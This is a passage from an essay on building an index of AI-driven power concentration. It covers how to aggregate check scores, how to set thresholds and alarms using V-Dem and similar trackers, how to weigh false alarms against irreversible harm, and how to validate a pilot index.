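Concentration now equals the smallest failure among the checks, where a check's failure is one minus its score, so it is high only when every check has failed. If three checks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, concentration is 0.1 instead of 0.8.

State A's concentration of power is 0.4 on either assumption. State B's five scores give a concentration of 0.95, which is almost complete, if every check is needed, but 0 if one check is enough.

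Both formulas also assume something about when checks fail. Suppose a check's score is the share of situations in which it works, and three checks each work in 60% of situations.

| How the failures overlap | All three work | At least one works |
|---|---|---|
| All fail in the same situations | 60% | 60% |
| Failures are unrelated | 22% | 94% |
| Failures overlap as little as possible | 0% | 100% |

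The minimum and the maximum both correspond to the top row, which is the most optimistic assumption for a chain and the most pessimistic for alternatives. The minimum is therefore optimistic for a chain, although it is known for being strict. If the failures were unrelated, a product would suit a chain better, as in the earlier example of the constitutional court that stopped only 22% of unlawful measures.

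Where AI is involved, it seems wise to doubt that one check will work when another fails. If soldiers, judges and journalists all relied on AI systems from one supplier, someone who controlled that supplier could disable several checks at once. Treating the failures as unrelated would hide this risk. State A's five checks each fail in 40% of situations, so at least one would work in 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, of situations, and a country with five mediocre checks would look almost perfectly safe.

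### A rule that uses both

Few political systems consist only of necessary conditions or only of alternatives, so an index may need different rules at different levels. V-Dem already combines rules this way when it scores whether a leader is elected. Where one person is both head of state and head of government, that person counts as elected if chosen by voters directly or by an elected legislature. The score is the higher of the scores for these two routes. The score for the second route is a product, because the legislature must both be elected and appoint the leader. In Myanmar, parliament chose the president, and voters directly elected 75% of parliament's members. Teorell and colleagues therefore scored the direct route 0 and the indirect route 0.75 × 1, which gave a result of 0.75.

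*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores AI legislation by taking the higher of a country's scores for national and supranational law, so that members of the European Union do not get credit twice. It then averages the result with other scores, such as one for corruption.

The five checks could fit together in a similar way. Suppose the two main threats are a leader seizing power by force and a company using exclusive AI systems to dominate the country. Soldiers and police could refuse to help the leader, or citizens could withhold their work and taxes. Courts and the legislature could restrain the company, or rivals with comparable systems could compete with it. Someone who wants power will choose the easier way to get it, so a country is only as safe as its weaker defence. Both defences also require people to know what is happening.

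Write i for independent information, s for soldiers and police who can refuse, w for dependence on citizens' work and taxes, c for courts and legislature, and a for access to AI and chips. The rule is then

dispersal = min(i, max(s, w), max(c, a))

Concentration is 1 minus this value:

concentration = max(1 − i, min(1 − s, 1 − w), min(1 − c, 1 − a))

The following table compares this rule with the plain mean. Failed checks score 0.05 and all others score 1, except in State A. The last column shows a softer version of the rule.

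| Case | Mean | Nested rule | Softer nested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, 0.6 on every check | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| State B, automated army | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| State B, controlled information | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Automated army and obedient courts | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| Automated army, and no need for citizens' work or taxes | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The mean gives the last two countries the same score, although only the bottom one has lost both of its defences against a seizure by force. The nested rule separates them. But it also gives a perfect score to a country with an automated army and obedient courts, which is hard to accept because losing one defence makes a country less safe even if the other remains. The rule takes a maximum, so it shows whether any defence is left but not whether there is a backup.

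The softer version replaces each maximum with the mean of the pair, giving min(i, (s + w)/2, (c + a)/2). The mean of two scores is halfway between their minimum and maximum, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows whether one check could fully replace the other. The country with the automated army then scores 0.525, which reflects the lost reserve but is too high for a dictatorship.

Any nested rule depends on a theory about politics, and this one may be wrong. Strikers might not be able to stop a leader whose machines can break up a strike. In that case, citizens' work is a check only if someone can also refuse to send the machines. The rule should then use min(s, w) instead of max(s, w), and the country with the automated army would score 0.05. An index team could ask country experts whether a strike would succeed if the security forces obeyed every order. It should ask again for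 each edition, because automation can make both checks necessary where either one used to be enough.

### What strict rules cost

Taking the minimum discards most of the information the team collected. A country with one check at 0.3 and four at 1 gets the same score as a country with 0.3 on all five. If a government improved four of its checks but left the lowest one unchanged, its score would not rise.

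The minimum is also more sensitive to rating errors than the mean. If raters mistakenly gave State A's courts 0.2 instead of 0.6, its mean would fall from 0.60 to 0.52, but its minimum would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Even without a large mistake, random error pulls the minimum down. Suppose all five true scores are 0.6 and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean will average 0.6, but the minimum will average about 0.48 because the lowest rating belongs to the check that raters underrated most. With ten checks, the minimum would average about 0.45, so adding checks would make power in the country look more concentrated. The maximum is biased upward and would average about 0.72 with five checks.

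V-Dem carries the uncertainty of its components into the final score. It randomly draws 900 plausible values for each component, applies the formula to each set of draws, and reports the median with a range, as Coppedge and colleagues describe. A team that used a minimum should do the same, but the range would not remove the minimum's downward bias. The team could estimate that bias by simulation, or take the minimum over a few well-measured groups of checks instead of many single scores, as the softer nested rule does.

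Products have a different weakness. They crowd most imperfect countries near 0. A country with 0.3 on all five checks has a product of 0.002. Raising every check to 0.5 would be a major reform, yet the product would rise only to 0.031. Teorell and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The product mainly distinguished among countries with high averages, while the average distinguished among those with products close to 0, which was another reason for using both. A product also depends on how many components the team divides the concept into. If the team scored courts and the legislature separately and gave State A 0.6 for each, A's product would fall from 0.078 to 0.047, although nothing in the country had changed. A geometric mean would stay at 0.6 in that case and would spread out the lower scores, but it still falls to 0 whenever one component does.

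Multiplication also requires that 0 and 1 have a clear meaning. V-Dem's factor analysis produces scores with no natural zero, which the team converts to a scale from 0 to 1 using the normal distribution. A score in the middle of the original scale becomes 0.5, but this does not mean that the elections were half clean. A country that scores 1 for elected officials and suffrage and 0.5 for the other three components gets a product of 0.125, which partly reflects the conversion. The sample question about arresting the opposition avoids this problem because its lowest and highest answers describe specific outcomes.

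Missing scores need more care under a strict rule, such as taking the minimum, than under an average. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* averages only the non-zero values for some of its scores. Leaving a missing value out of a mean amounts to assuming that it equals the average of the others, but leaving it out of a minimum means assuming that it isn't the lowest, which is riskier. If State B's government kept its one failing check secret, B's minimum would jump from 0.05 to 1. The team should instead publish lower and upper bounds, like those for the AI Pluralism Index. State B's bounds would be 0 and 1, so readers would see that the published data can't show whether power is concentrated.

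### Publishing no single number

An index team can also decline to combine the components. International IDEA publishes 30 separate indices and no overall score. It argues that countries can organise democracy in many ways and fulfil its principles to different degrees, so separate measures are more informative than a single "mash-up" index. This is a good argument where users want to know what to repair, because a minister can't tell from an overall score of 0.62 whether to start with the courts or the army.

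Still, International IDEA has to combine 155 indicators to produce its 30 indices, which include one each for representation, rights, the rule of law and participation. By not publishing an overall score, it avoids only the last and most contested decision, which is how to combine these four main scores. A journalist who wants a ranking could average them, which would let high participation make up for a weak rule of law. That fits poorly with International IDEA's view that popular control and political equality are both necessary for democracy.

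Another argument for using one number is practical. Kim and colleagues say the Human Development Index and the HHI became influential partly because they turn a complicated concept into a figure that people can follow over time. They hope an index of AI power would attract similar attention, but they doubt that one number can capture an actor's total power.

For AI-driven power, the team should publish the five check scores first and treat any combined score as secondary. One advantage of a nested rule is that the team can always name the check or pair of checks that determines the result. It could report State B as "0.05, because of information", and a reader who doubted the score would know which evidence to examine. The team should also publish each country's rank under a plain mean and under the minimum. The choice of rule matters little where the two ranks are close, but where they differ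 as much as they do for State B, the team should explain which checks it considers necessary in that country and why.

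## Set thresholds and alarms

A parliamentary committee that learns its country scores 0.62 for its check on armed forces still has to decide whether to act. People want categories as well as scores partly because such decisions are often yes-or-no. An aid agency either funds a programme or doesn't, and a researcher who studies how long democracies last needs to know the year each one ended. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) mentions studies that used categories to examine aid, democratic decline and regime survival.

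Cutting a continuous score into categories discards information. Suppose countries' scores follow a bell curve and a researcher splits them at the middle. The two categories then correlate with the original scores at √(2/π), or about 0.80, so they keep about 64% (0.80 squared) of the variation. If the cutoff is 0.5, the split also groups a country at 0.51 with one at 0.95 rather than one at 0.49.

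### Kinds, degrees and steps

Some political scientists think democracy should be measured as a yes-or-no question. Adam Przeworski, José Antonio Cheibub and their colleagues argued that a country whose voters can't remove the government isn't a democracy, however free its newspapers are. In their view, only countries that pass that test can differ in the quality of their democracy. As Lührmann and colleagues describe the test, voters must elect the legislature, and either voters or the legislature must choose the chief executive. There must also be more than one legal party, and power must have changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent into office.

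These rules leave coders little room for judgement, but the last one can be badly wrong. It classed Botswana as an autocracy for decades because the same party kept winning, while V-Dem classed the country as a democracy for more than 50 years. The party lost in 2024, after nearly 60 years in government, and handed over power peacefully. With a similar rule for power concentration, coders would have to wait until somebody had stopped a leader, which is too late for a warning.

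Kenneth Bollen and Robert Jackman argued in 1989 that democracy is always a matter of degree, and that sorting countries into two categories lumps together ones that differ greatly. A continuous score avoids this, but its users still disagree about where to draw the line between democracies and other countries. Lührmann and colleagues cite a count of at least 14 ways researchers have used Freedom House's ratings to identify democracies, and at least 18 for Polity's. They think the choice between categories and degrees should depend on the research question, which seems right.

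The lexical index of electoral democracy, which Svend-Erik Skaaning, John Gerring and Henrikas Bartusevičius published in 2015, arranges its conditions as a series of steps. A country's score is the highest step it reaches without missing an earlier one.

| Score | What the country has |
|---|---|
| 0 | No national elections |
| 1 | Elections, but with one party or none |
| 2 | Elections with several parties for the legislature |
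| 3 | The same for the executive |
| 4 | Elections that the opposition could win |
| 5 | The vote for all men |
| 6 | The vote for all women too |

A one-party state where every adult can vote scores 1, because it misses the second step. Switzerland before 1971 scores 5. Each score corresponds to a recognisable situation, whereas a score of 0.62 does not. The drawbacks are that everyone has to accept the order of the steps and that a country gets no credit for any step above the first one it misses.

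Steps would suit checks in which each stage depends on the one before. For courts, the steps could be that people can find out about a decision, they can challenge it, an independent judge hears the case, the government sometimes loses, and it complies when it loses. Steps would suit access to AI less well, because no particular form of access has to come first.

### How V-Dem draws its lines

Regimes of the World, a classification by Lührmann and colleagues, sorts countries into four types using cut-offs on V-Dem's indices and separate tests on single indicators scored from 0 to 4.

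| Question | Requirements | If the country fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a democracy? | More than 2 for multiparty elections, more than 2 for free and fair elections, and more than 0.5 on the electoral index | Autocracy |
| Is the democracy liberal? | More than 3 for predictable law enforcement, more than 3 for access to justice for men and for women, and more than 0.8 on the liberal component | Electoral democracy |
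| Does the autocracy hold multiparty elections? | More than 1 for elections to the legislature and for those to the executive | Closed autocracy |

The separate tests exist because a country could score above 0.5 on the electoral index without having free elections. Lührmann and colleagues admit that the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8 are arbitrary. They added the tests on law enforcement and access to justice after an earlier version classed Hungary and Tunisia as liberal democracies in 2016. Correcting implausible results this way is reasonable, but it means the boundaries between categories partly reflect what the researchers already believed about particular countries.

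V-Dem puts a country in a grey zone, marked with a plus or minus sign, if the 68% range for its score includes a cut-off. Macedonia scored 0.53 on the electoral index in 2016, but its range extended down to 0.48, below the cut-off for democracy, so V-Dem classed it as a democracy that might be an autocracy. For 2025, V-Dem's best estimate is 87 democracies, but the number could be from 74 to 95.

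A country's type doesn't always follow its score. Italy counts as a liberal democracy with 0.64 on the liberal democracy index, while Canada (0.74) and the United Kingdom (0.69) count as electoral democracies. The liberal components of Canada and the United Kingdom are well above 0.8, so under the 2018 rules both must have failed a test on law enforcement or access to justice. All three countries are in grey zones. Canada shares its category with Bolivia, which scores 0.35.

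### The United States changes category

In the *Democracy Report 2026*, the United States moved from liberal to electoral democracy, after more than 50 years in the higher category. The liberal democracy index, whose fall from 0.75 to 0.57 made headlines, doesn't determine the category. The country's electoral index was 0.74, far above the cut-off of 0.5, but its liberal component was 0.75, just below the cut-off of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.06. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 0.69 to 0.81, which includes the cut-off, so V-Dem marks the country "ED+", an electoral democracy that could belong to the higher category. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 20% chance that the true value was above 0.8.

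The liberal component is the average of three scores. For 2025 they were 0.61 for legislative constraints on the executive, 0.84 for judicial constraints, and 0.82 for civil rights and equality before the law. The legislative score had been 0.86 a year earlier. If it had stayed there, the average would have been 0.84, above the threshold of 0.8, so the country's new category depended heavily on how experts judged Congress. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and if it investigates the president more often, the component could rise above 0.8 again even if the courts grew no stronger. To return to its old category, the country would still have to pass the tests on law enforcement and access to justice, where its scores also fell.

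In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write that the breakpoints between categories are arbitrary, and that countries may be quite dissimilar within a category and quite similar across categories. V-Dem's steering committee has never officially endorsed the four categories. The investigators also find some of the report's conclusions overstated, and point out that the liberal index did not change significantly in 175 of 179 countries. But they don't dispute the American decline, which they call the year's big story.

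That distinction seems right, because the drop of 0.18 is more than three times the standard deviation of the 2025 score and so is much better established than the change of category. The University of Gothenburg's press summary, *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*, also reports the decline as a fall of 24% and as a drop from 20th to 51st place. Neither figure depends on a cut-off, although the rank depends on how close together other countries' scores are.

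The economist Basu considers V-Dem's work rigorous, but notes in *The problem of assessing democratic decline* that a major power could undermine people's rights in other countries while keeping its own institutions democratic. This need not change any country's score. A threshold on national scores would also miss a government that used its control of AI only against foreigners.

### Level, speed and single events

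A category is a threshold on level. An alarm can also respond to the speed of change, or to a single event.

| Threshold | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Level | A check score below 0.5 | A rapid fall from 0.95 to 0.60 |
| Speed | A fall of 0.10 within three years | A country where one person has held power for decades |
| Event | A law gives one office command of all police drones | A change that nobody can date, such as officials gradually ceasing to check an AI system |

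V-Dem uses a speed threshold to identify autocratization, its term for a country becoming less democratic from any starting point. In *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020) start an episode when the electoral index falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and count it only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends if the index rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over several, or if five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01. They chose five years because that is a typical electoral cycle. The documentation for V-Dem Institute's *get_eps* software lists the same values as defaults, and the 2026 report mentions only small adjustments.

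The American electoral index fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025, reaching the required total in a single year. Slow declines take much longer to qualify. Cambodia's episode began after 2015, but V-Dem identified it only with the 2025 data. A country that lost 0.009 every year would never start an episode, even though it would lose 0.18 in twenty years.

A speed alarm also stops once scores settle at a low level, which is why Russia and Türkiye are no longer on the list of autocratizing countries. Fewer alarms can therefore mean that leaders have succeeded in concentrating power, so an index also needs a level threshold to distinguish this from improvement.

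To warn earlier, V-Dem keeps a Watchlist of countries whose scores have changed by at least 0.075 toward the threshold of 0.10, and a longer list of those that have passed 0.05. It treats smaller changes than that as noise. Of the ten countries it newly identified as autocratizing in the 2026 report, four had been on the previous Watchlist and two more had been at least halfway to the threshold. The United States was not among these six. A list of countries close to a threshold is useful for slow declines but gives little warning of sudden ones.

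### Trackers that follow events

The Human Rights Foundation, an American non-profit, launched the Tyranny Tracker in February 2026. In *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding*, the tracker's makers, El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026), argue that composite scores can miss the moment when a democracy breaks down. Their researchers compare government actions with a list of indicators, write up the evidence without scoring it, and class each of 179 countries and territories as democratic, hybrid authoritarian or fully authoritarian. The foundation reviews the classifications every year "or whenever merited", so it can reclassify a country without waiting for the next edition.

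The main test is whether the result is uncertain when a court reviews an abuse by the executive. If judges predictably approve whatever the government does, the country is probably no longer a democracy. El-Hage and colleagues class Singapore as hybrid authoritarian because its courts, though efficient, rarely if ever rule against the executive in politically sensitive cases. They find that courts can still check the government in Mexico, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy with a plus sign.

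This test would transfer well to AI. A researcher could ask whether anyone could predict the outcome if a citizen challenged the government's use of an AI system against the opposition. But the foundation's regional policy heads make the final decisions, and without scores or published uncertainty, outsiders can't easily tell how close a country was to the line between categories. The tracker's makers also look for abuses that accumulate and persist, so one alarming prosecution doesn't change a country's category.

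International IDEA's Democracy Tracker is closer to an alarm. It has covered 173 countries every month since August 2022. Analysts report an event if it concerns democracy as the organisation defines it and has changed the situation so much that the country's annual scores will very likely change. They rate its impact on a five-point scale, from exceptionally negative to exceptionally positive. If a relevant event has not changed the situation that much, they can still report it as an event "to watch" if it is notable in itself and very likely to have a significant impact within 12 months.

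A measure of exposure needs the "to watch" category because it allows a report before any harm has occurred. A contract to automate a country's riot police could qualify on the day the minister signed it. But the impact ratings aren't comparable between countries or over time, so nobody should add them up into a score.

The tracker also depends on what becomes public, since its analysts work mainly from news and expert reports. When journalists reveal a long-standing problem, the analysts add it to the country's background profile and don't treat it as a new event. So if a newspaper discovered that software had been approving detentions for two years, the analysts might not write an event report. An index of AI-driven power should make such a discovery itself a trigger, because secrecy can hide the failure of a check.

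### The arithmetic of false alarms

Faster alarms give more warning, but most of them may be false. Suppose a check on power is about to fail in 2% of cases, and an alarm goes off in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 cases, the alarm goes off in 16 of the 20 where a check is about to fail and in 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, are true.

In general, if p is the share of cases that are real, s the share of real cases that the alarm catches, and f the share of other cases in which it goes off, then

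share of alarms that are true = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Most alarms here are false because safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of danger from 2% to 14%, while the absence of one lowers it to about 0.5%. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed dangers, and vice versa. The error rates in the first and last rows of the table are invented but plausible.

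| Threshold | Real cases caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (s = 95%, f = 30%) | 19 | 294 | 6% |
| Original (s = 80%, f = 10%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Strict (s = 50%, f = 1%) | 10 | 10 | 51% |

Rarer dangers make the problem worse. According to V-Dem, only 0.14% of one-year changes since 1789 were larger falls than the American one in 2025. If the original alarm were used to predict events that rare, about 1% of its alarms would be true. Using several alarms also adds false positives. If each of the five checks had its own alarm with a false-positive rate of 10%, and the errors were independent, 41% of safe countries would set off at least one.

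Requiring a second source to confirm an alarm reduces false warnings. If a second, independent alarm had the same error rates and the team acted only when both went off, 57% of the warnings it acted on would be true, but it would catch only 64% of real cases. The two sources have to be independent, such as an expert rating followed by an inspection.

A true alarm doesn't mean the worst will happen either. Maerz (2021) reports that only about 32% of episodes of movement towards or away from democracy led to a change of regime. Of the 28 countries on V-Dem's current list of autocratizing countries that started as democracies, 15 have become autocracies.

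### When the harm cannot be undone

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the cost of a response and the loss from a missed case. If a response costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth making when the probability of danger is greater than C/L. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit, and a missed case causes a loss of 20 units if people can later repair the damage or 200 if they can't. Inspectors should then act when the probability is above 5% if the damage is repairable, and above 0.5% if it isn't.

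In the same example, the sensitive threshold catches three more real cases than the original one but requires 199 more inspections. If the damage is repairable, catching those cases prevents 3 × 20 = 60 units of damage, less than the 199 units the extra inspections take. If the damage is permanent, it prevents 600 units. Irreversibility can therefore justify an alarm that is wrong 94% of the time, assuming every inspection of a real case prevents the damage. If only a quarter did, the sensitive threshold would prevent 150 units of permanent damage and would no longer be worth using.

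By V-Dem's count, countries have reversed roughly 70% of autocratization episodes in the current wave, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. AI could make reversals less common if rulers no longer needed the people who might resist them, but nobody has data on this yet. A team that wants a lower threshold on the grounds that the harm would be permanent should explain why it expects the usual means of recovery to fail.

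If the loss from concentrated power is treated as infinite, any probability above zero justifies any response, and the alarm no longer matters. Drastic responses can also cause permanent harm. For example, a government that took over every data centre after a false alarm would itself have concentrated power. A low threshold is therefore suitable for triggering inspections and the publication of more data, which do little damage if the alarm is wrong, but emergency powers need much stronger evidence.

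### Why fixed cut-offs decay

A cut-off can also become outdated if it applies to a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about. Several AI laws single out models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its cut-off at 10²⁶. Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before a model is finished, and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

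Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, because they let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. A fixed compute threshold therefore gradually stops covering the models legislators had in mind.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at first would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. It would then be below the European cut-off as well, despite being just as capable. Lowering the cut-off would help for a while, but would also bring in more harmless models.

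Fixed cut-offs can also become too broad. A rule might cover anyone who owns at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, which was about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the total doubled every seven months, the same amount would be about 0.03% of it 28 months later. A cut-off based on an owner's share of the total would avoid this. For models, direct tests of what they can do are a better basis than compute, although the tests need updating too. Compute is still useful for measuring resources.

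### Bands, review dates and actions

An index of power concentration should divide its scores into several bands, each with an agreed response, so that a small change in a score never triggers a drastic measure. The numbers below are illustrative, and anyone building a real index would have to adjust them to its error rates.

| Band | When a check enters it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A score of 0.7 or more and no recent fall | Rate the check once a year |
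| Watch | A score from 0.5 to 0.7, or a fall of 0.05 in a year | Request records and ask a second panel for ratings within three months |
| Warning | A score from 0.3 to 0.5, a fall of 0.10 within three years, or a listed event | Send independent inspectors and hold a public hearing within 60 days |
| Critical | A score below 0.3, confirmed by inspectors | Parliament votes on halting further automation of the function for 90 days, and must vote again to extend the halt |

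A fall of 0.05 will often be noise, but that is acceptable where the only response is to ask for records. The list of events should be short and specific, with entries such as a law that allows arrests without a human decision, or a merger of the two leading AI developers. In a country whose parliament no longer acts independently, the last response is worthless, and the decision would fall to outsiders such as governments that license chip exports.

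The team should publish every band that the score's range touches. If the committee's score of 0.62 has a range from 0.52 to 0.72, the check is in the watch band but might belong in the routine band. The team could keep checks from moving back and forth over tiny changes by returning a check to a better band only after it has scored at least 0.05 above the line in two editions.

Each cut-off should also expire on a set date unless the team renews it. Cut-offs for proxies such as compute should probably last a year at most, while those for check scores could last three. In 2023, US competition agencies lowered their HHI threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800. Whenever a cut-off changes, the team should apply the new one to earlier years too, so that readers don't mistake the revision for a change in the world. It should also announce the new cut-off before the next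 scores are known. Otherwise, a government just below it could lobby for a lower one.

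## Test the finished index

Even well-designed bands and alarms don't help if the score measures something other than power concentration. Breustedt (2020), in *Improving the Measurement Validity of Quantitative Empirical Assessments of Democracy*, points out that validity depends on every step from the definition to the aggregation, and that comparisons between countries also require the measurement to work the same way in each. A mistake at any step can make the score invalid, so builders need several tests that catch different mistakes.

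A pilot index that Snell, Mohamed and colleagues published in 2026 shows how the tests work. They published it for CORDA, a student group that runs a fellowship on AI and democracy. The index estimates how vulnerable 27 countries are to democratic decline that AI makes worse. Each country's score is the mean of five "drivers", built from 29 indicators about AI and 88 about democracy in general.

| Driver | What it is meant to capture |
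|---|---|
| Economic inequality | AI replaces workers, and governments depend less on income tax |
| Information environment | Synthetic content and targeted propaganda spread |
| Elite defection | A few people accumulate capital, and the groups that share power split |
| State capacity | AI develops faster than governments can regulate it |
| Polarization | Algorithms amplify outrage and narrow what people see |

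A high score means low vulnerability. Denmark came first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6. Snell and colleagues call the index an early pilot and invite criticism.

### Content

To test content, the team compares the indicators with the definition. The index fails if part of the definition has no indicator, or if an indicator measures something outside the definition. For example, Møller and Skaaning criticise the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German foundation's rating, for counting the stability of democratic institutions as part of democracy. A country's democracy score could then rise because its institutions became more stable, even if they were no more democratic.

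The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide that Snell and colleagues followed, warns against mixing inputs and outputs. For example, an index meant to show how well a country innovates shouldn't add research spending to the number of new products. An index of power concentration would make the same mistake if it added purchases of police robots, a sign of exposure, to the number of protests the police had crushed.

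The pilot deliberately measures exposure. Snell and colleagues expect AI-driven decline to be harder to reverse than earlier declines, so they see little use in measuring damage only after it has happened. They name most of the gaps in the pilot's content. No driver covers AI inside the executive branch, where systems loyal to a head of state could replace officials who might object. They find this hard to measure because the danger depends on how a government deploys the systems. The pilot also ignores AI's possible benefits for democracy and assumes that political actors exploit AI deliberately, although institutions could weaken without anyone intending it. I would add that no driver covers the ability of soldiers or police to refuse an order, so a country could automate its army without a clear effect on its score.

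### Agreement with other measures

An index's scores should rise and fall with those of any good measure of the same concept. Democracy indices seem to pass this test overall, but not within every region. Møller and Skaaning found that the scores of V-Dem, EIU and the Bertelsmann index correlate with one another at 0.90 or 0.91. Within Western Europe and North America, the correlation between EIU and V-Dem was only 0.22.

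The high figure depends largely on comparisons that nobody finds difficult. Any reasonable measure puts Norway far above North Korea. If two measures have independent errors of the same size, their correlation is

r = T² / (T² + e²)

where T is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is that of the errors. Suppose e is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the world, where true scores might have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation would be 0.91. In a group of similar countries with a standard deviation of 0.04, it would be 0.20, although neither measure had become less accurate. These invented numbers come close to the real correlations, but differences between the indices' definitions probably matter too.

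An index of AI-driven power would have to distinguish between countries in that difficult group, because wealthy democracies hold most of the world's AI chips. A high worldwide correlation would be little evidence that it could do so.

Indices can also agree because they share errors. *Why Choice Matters* (Giebler, Ruth and Tanneberg, 2018) mentions research that found "method factors" in expert ratings of democracy, meaning that part of a score reflects how the raters worked. Indices that agree about which countries are more democratic may also disagree about change over time. By 2018, Freedom House had reported twelve consecutive years of decline, but a comparison of four indices, including Freedom House's, had found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy between 2000 and 2013.

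Overlapping content makes agreement even less informative. The OECD handbook advises removing any indicator that an index shares with the measure it is compared to. Suppose an index gives three quarters of its weight to a general democracy score and one quarter to an AI score, and the AI score is random noise with the same spread. The index would still correlate with the democracy score at

0.75 / √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.95

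About three quarters of the pilot's indicators describe democracy in general, so a high correlation with V-Dem would not show that the AI indicators measure what they are meant to. A better test would use the 29 AI indicators alone. They could be compared with the index in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which ranks AI policies and practices in 80 countries and puts Canada, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. The correlation may be weak even if both indices are sound, because a country can have a good AI policy while a single office controls its army. The team should therefore write down how strong a correlation it expects, and why, before calculating it.

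### Separation from wealth, AI capability and democracy

An index should also differ from measures of other things. The obvious one to check is wealth, because rich countries tend to have better courts, better statistics and more computers. The OECD handbook compares the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure, with income per head in OECD countries, and finds that income accounts for 47% of the variation. An index of technology ought to be related to wealth, but the same result for an index of power concentration would be a reason to look more closely. If income accounted for 90% of the variation, the index would hardly be worth building.

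A simple check is to compare countries with similar incomes. If the index still separates countries whose police catch planted errors from those whose police approve everything, it contains information that income doesn't. The pilot needs this check because its bottom third differs from the rest most on two drivers, economic inequality and state capacity, and both may be related to national wealth.

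The index should also be tested against general AI capability. A country with vast data centres and strong checks on power should score better than one with the same data centres and no checks. If every country with vast data centres scored badly, the index would be measuring technology rather than concentration of power.

Separating the index from democracy is harder, because a democratic country has some protection against power concentration. Snell and colleagues included the 88 general indicators so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies with the same AI capability. They drew on a conversation with a researcher whose case studies suggested that AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability under authoritarian rule. However, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which traces six AI systems used in countries ranging from the United States to China, finds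 features that enable authoritarianism in the systems of both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations.

If AI is more dangerous where institutions are weak, the gap in risk between a democracy and a dictatorship should widen as AI spreads. Adding the indicators together doesn't show this, because the gap would be the same at every level of AI use, including none. Suppose instead that risk is AI use multiplied by the weakness of institutions, which is 0.1 in the democracy and 0.8 in the dictatorship. With AI use at 0.1 in both countries, the risks are 0.01 and 0.08, a gap of 0.07. With AI use at 0.8, they are 0.08 and 0.64, a gap of 0.56.

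The pilot's top ten countries are all liberal democracies. Snell and colleagues attribute this to resilient institutions, which is plausible, but the choice of indicators also partly builds in the result. If all 117 indicators counted equally, a country with full marks on the general indicators would score at least 75 out of 100 even with zero on every AI indicator. Publishing a separate score for the AI indicators would show whether they add information that a democracy index lacks.

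### Known cases

A new index should give sensible results for cases that experts already understand. EIU's index for 2019 failed this test. It classed Singapore as a flawed democracy (6.02) and Guinea-Bissau as authoritarian (2.63), although Møller and Skaaning argue that Guinea-Bissau's recent elections had been more contested. EIU defines democracy broadly and adds up the parts, so Singapore's well-run state made up for its lack of free elections.

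The pilot ranks Denmark highest and China lowest, as any democracy index would. Harder comparisons are more informative, such as two democracies where only one has automated its police, or the same country before and after its leader took over the courts. For example, an index of how well checks work should score Hungary lower for 2014 than for 2009.

The team should choose the test cases and write down how it expects them to rank before it calculates any scores. Ideally, outsiders would choose some of the cases. If the team then adjusts the formula because a case's result looks wrong, that case has become part of the design and can no longer serve as a test. Keeping half of the cases sealed until the formula is final would help.

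### Sensitivity to the builder's choices

Index builders make many choices they could reasonably have made differently. The OECD handbook recommends varying these choices together. A computer picks a random combination, such as one set of weights, one aggregation rule and one indicator to leave out, and recalculates every country's rank. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of ranks for each country. An index fails if a country's rank depends mainly on choices that the builders can't justify.

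The handbook tried this on the Technology Achievement Index with 23 countries. On average, a country moved almost three places from its original rank. With equal weights, South Korea ranked 5th using an arithmetic mean and 16th using a geometric mean. The table shows how much each choice contributed to the variation in the average shift.

| Choice | Contribution on its own | Contribution including combinations with other choices |
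|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Leaving out one indicator | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Which expert's weights to use | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Method of turning opinions or data into weights | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Method of putting indicators on a common scale | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The middle column adds up to about 50%, so the other half of the variation came from combinations of choices. A team that changed one choice at a time would have missed that half and might have concluded that the weighting method hardly mattered. The last column adds up to more than 100% because it counts each combination once for every choice involved.

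Snell and colleagues report that their ranking was almost always stable when they changed how they filled gaps in the data, put indicators on a common scale and set weights, but not when they changed the aggregation rule. New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th under a geometric mean because its polarization score was weak compared with its other drivers.

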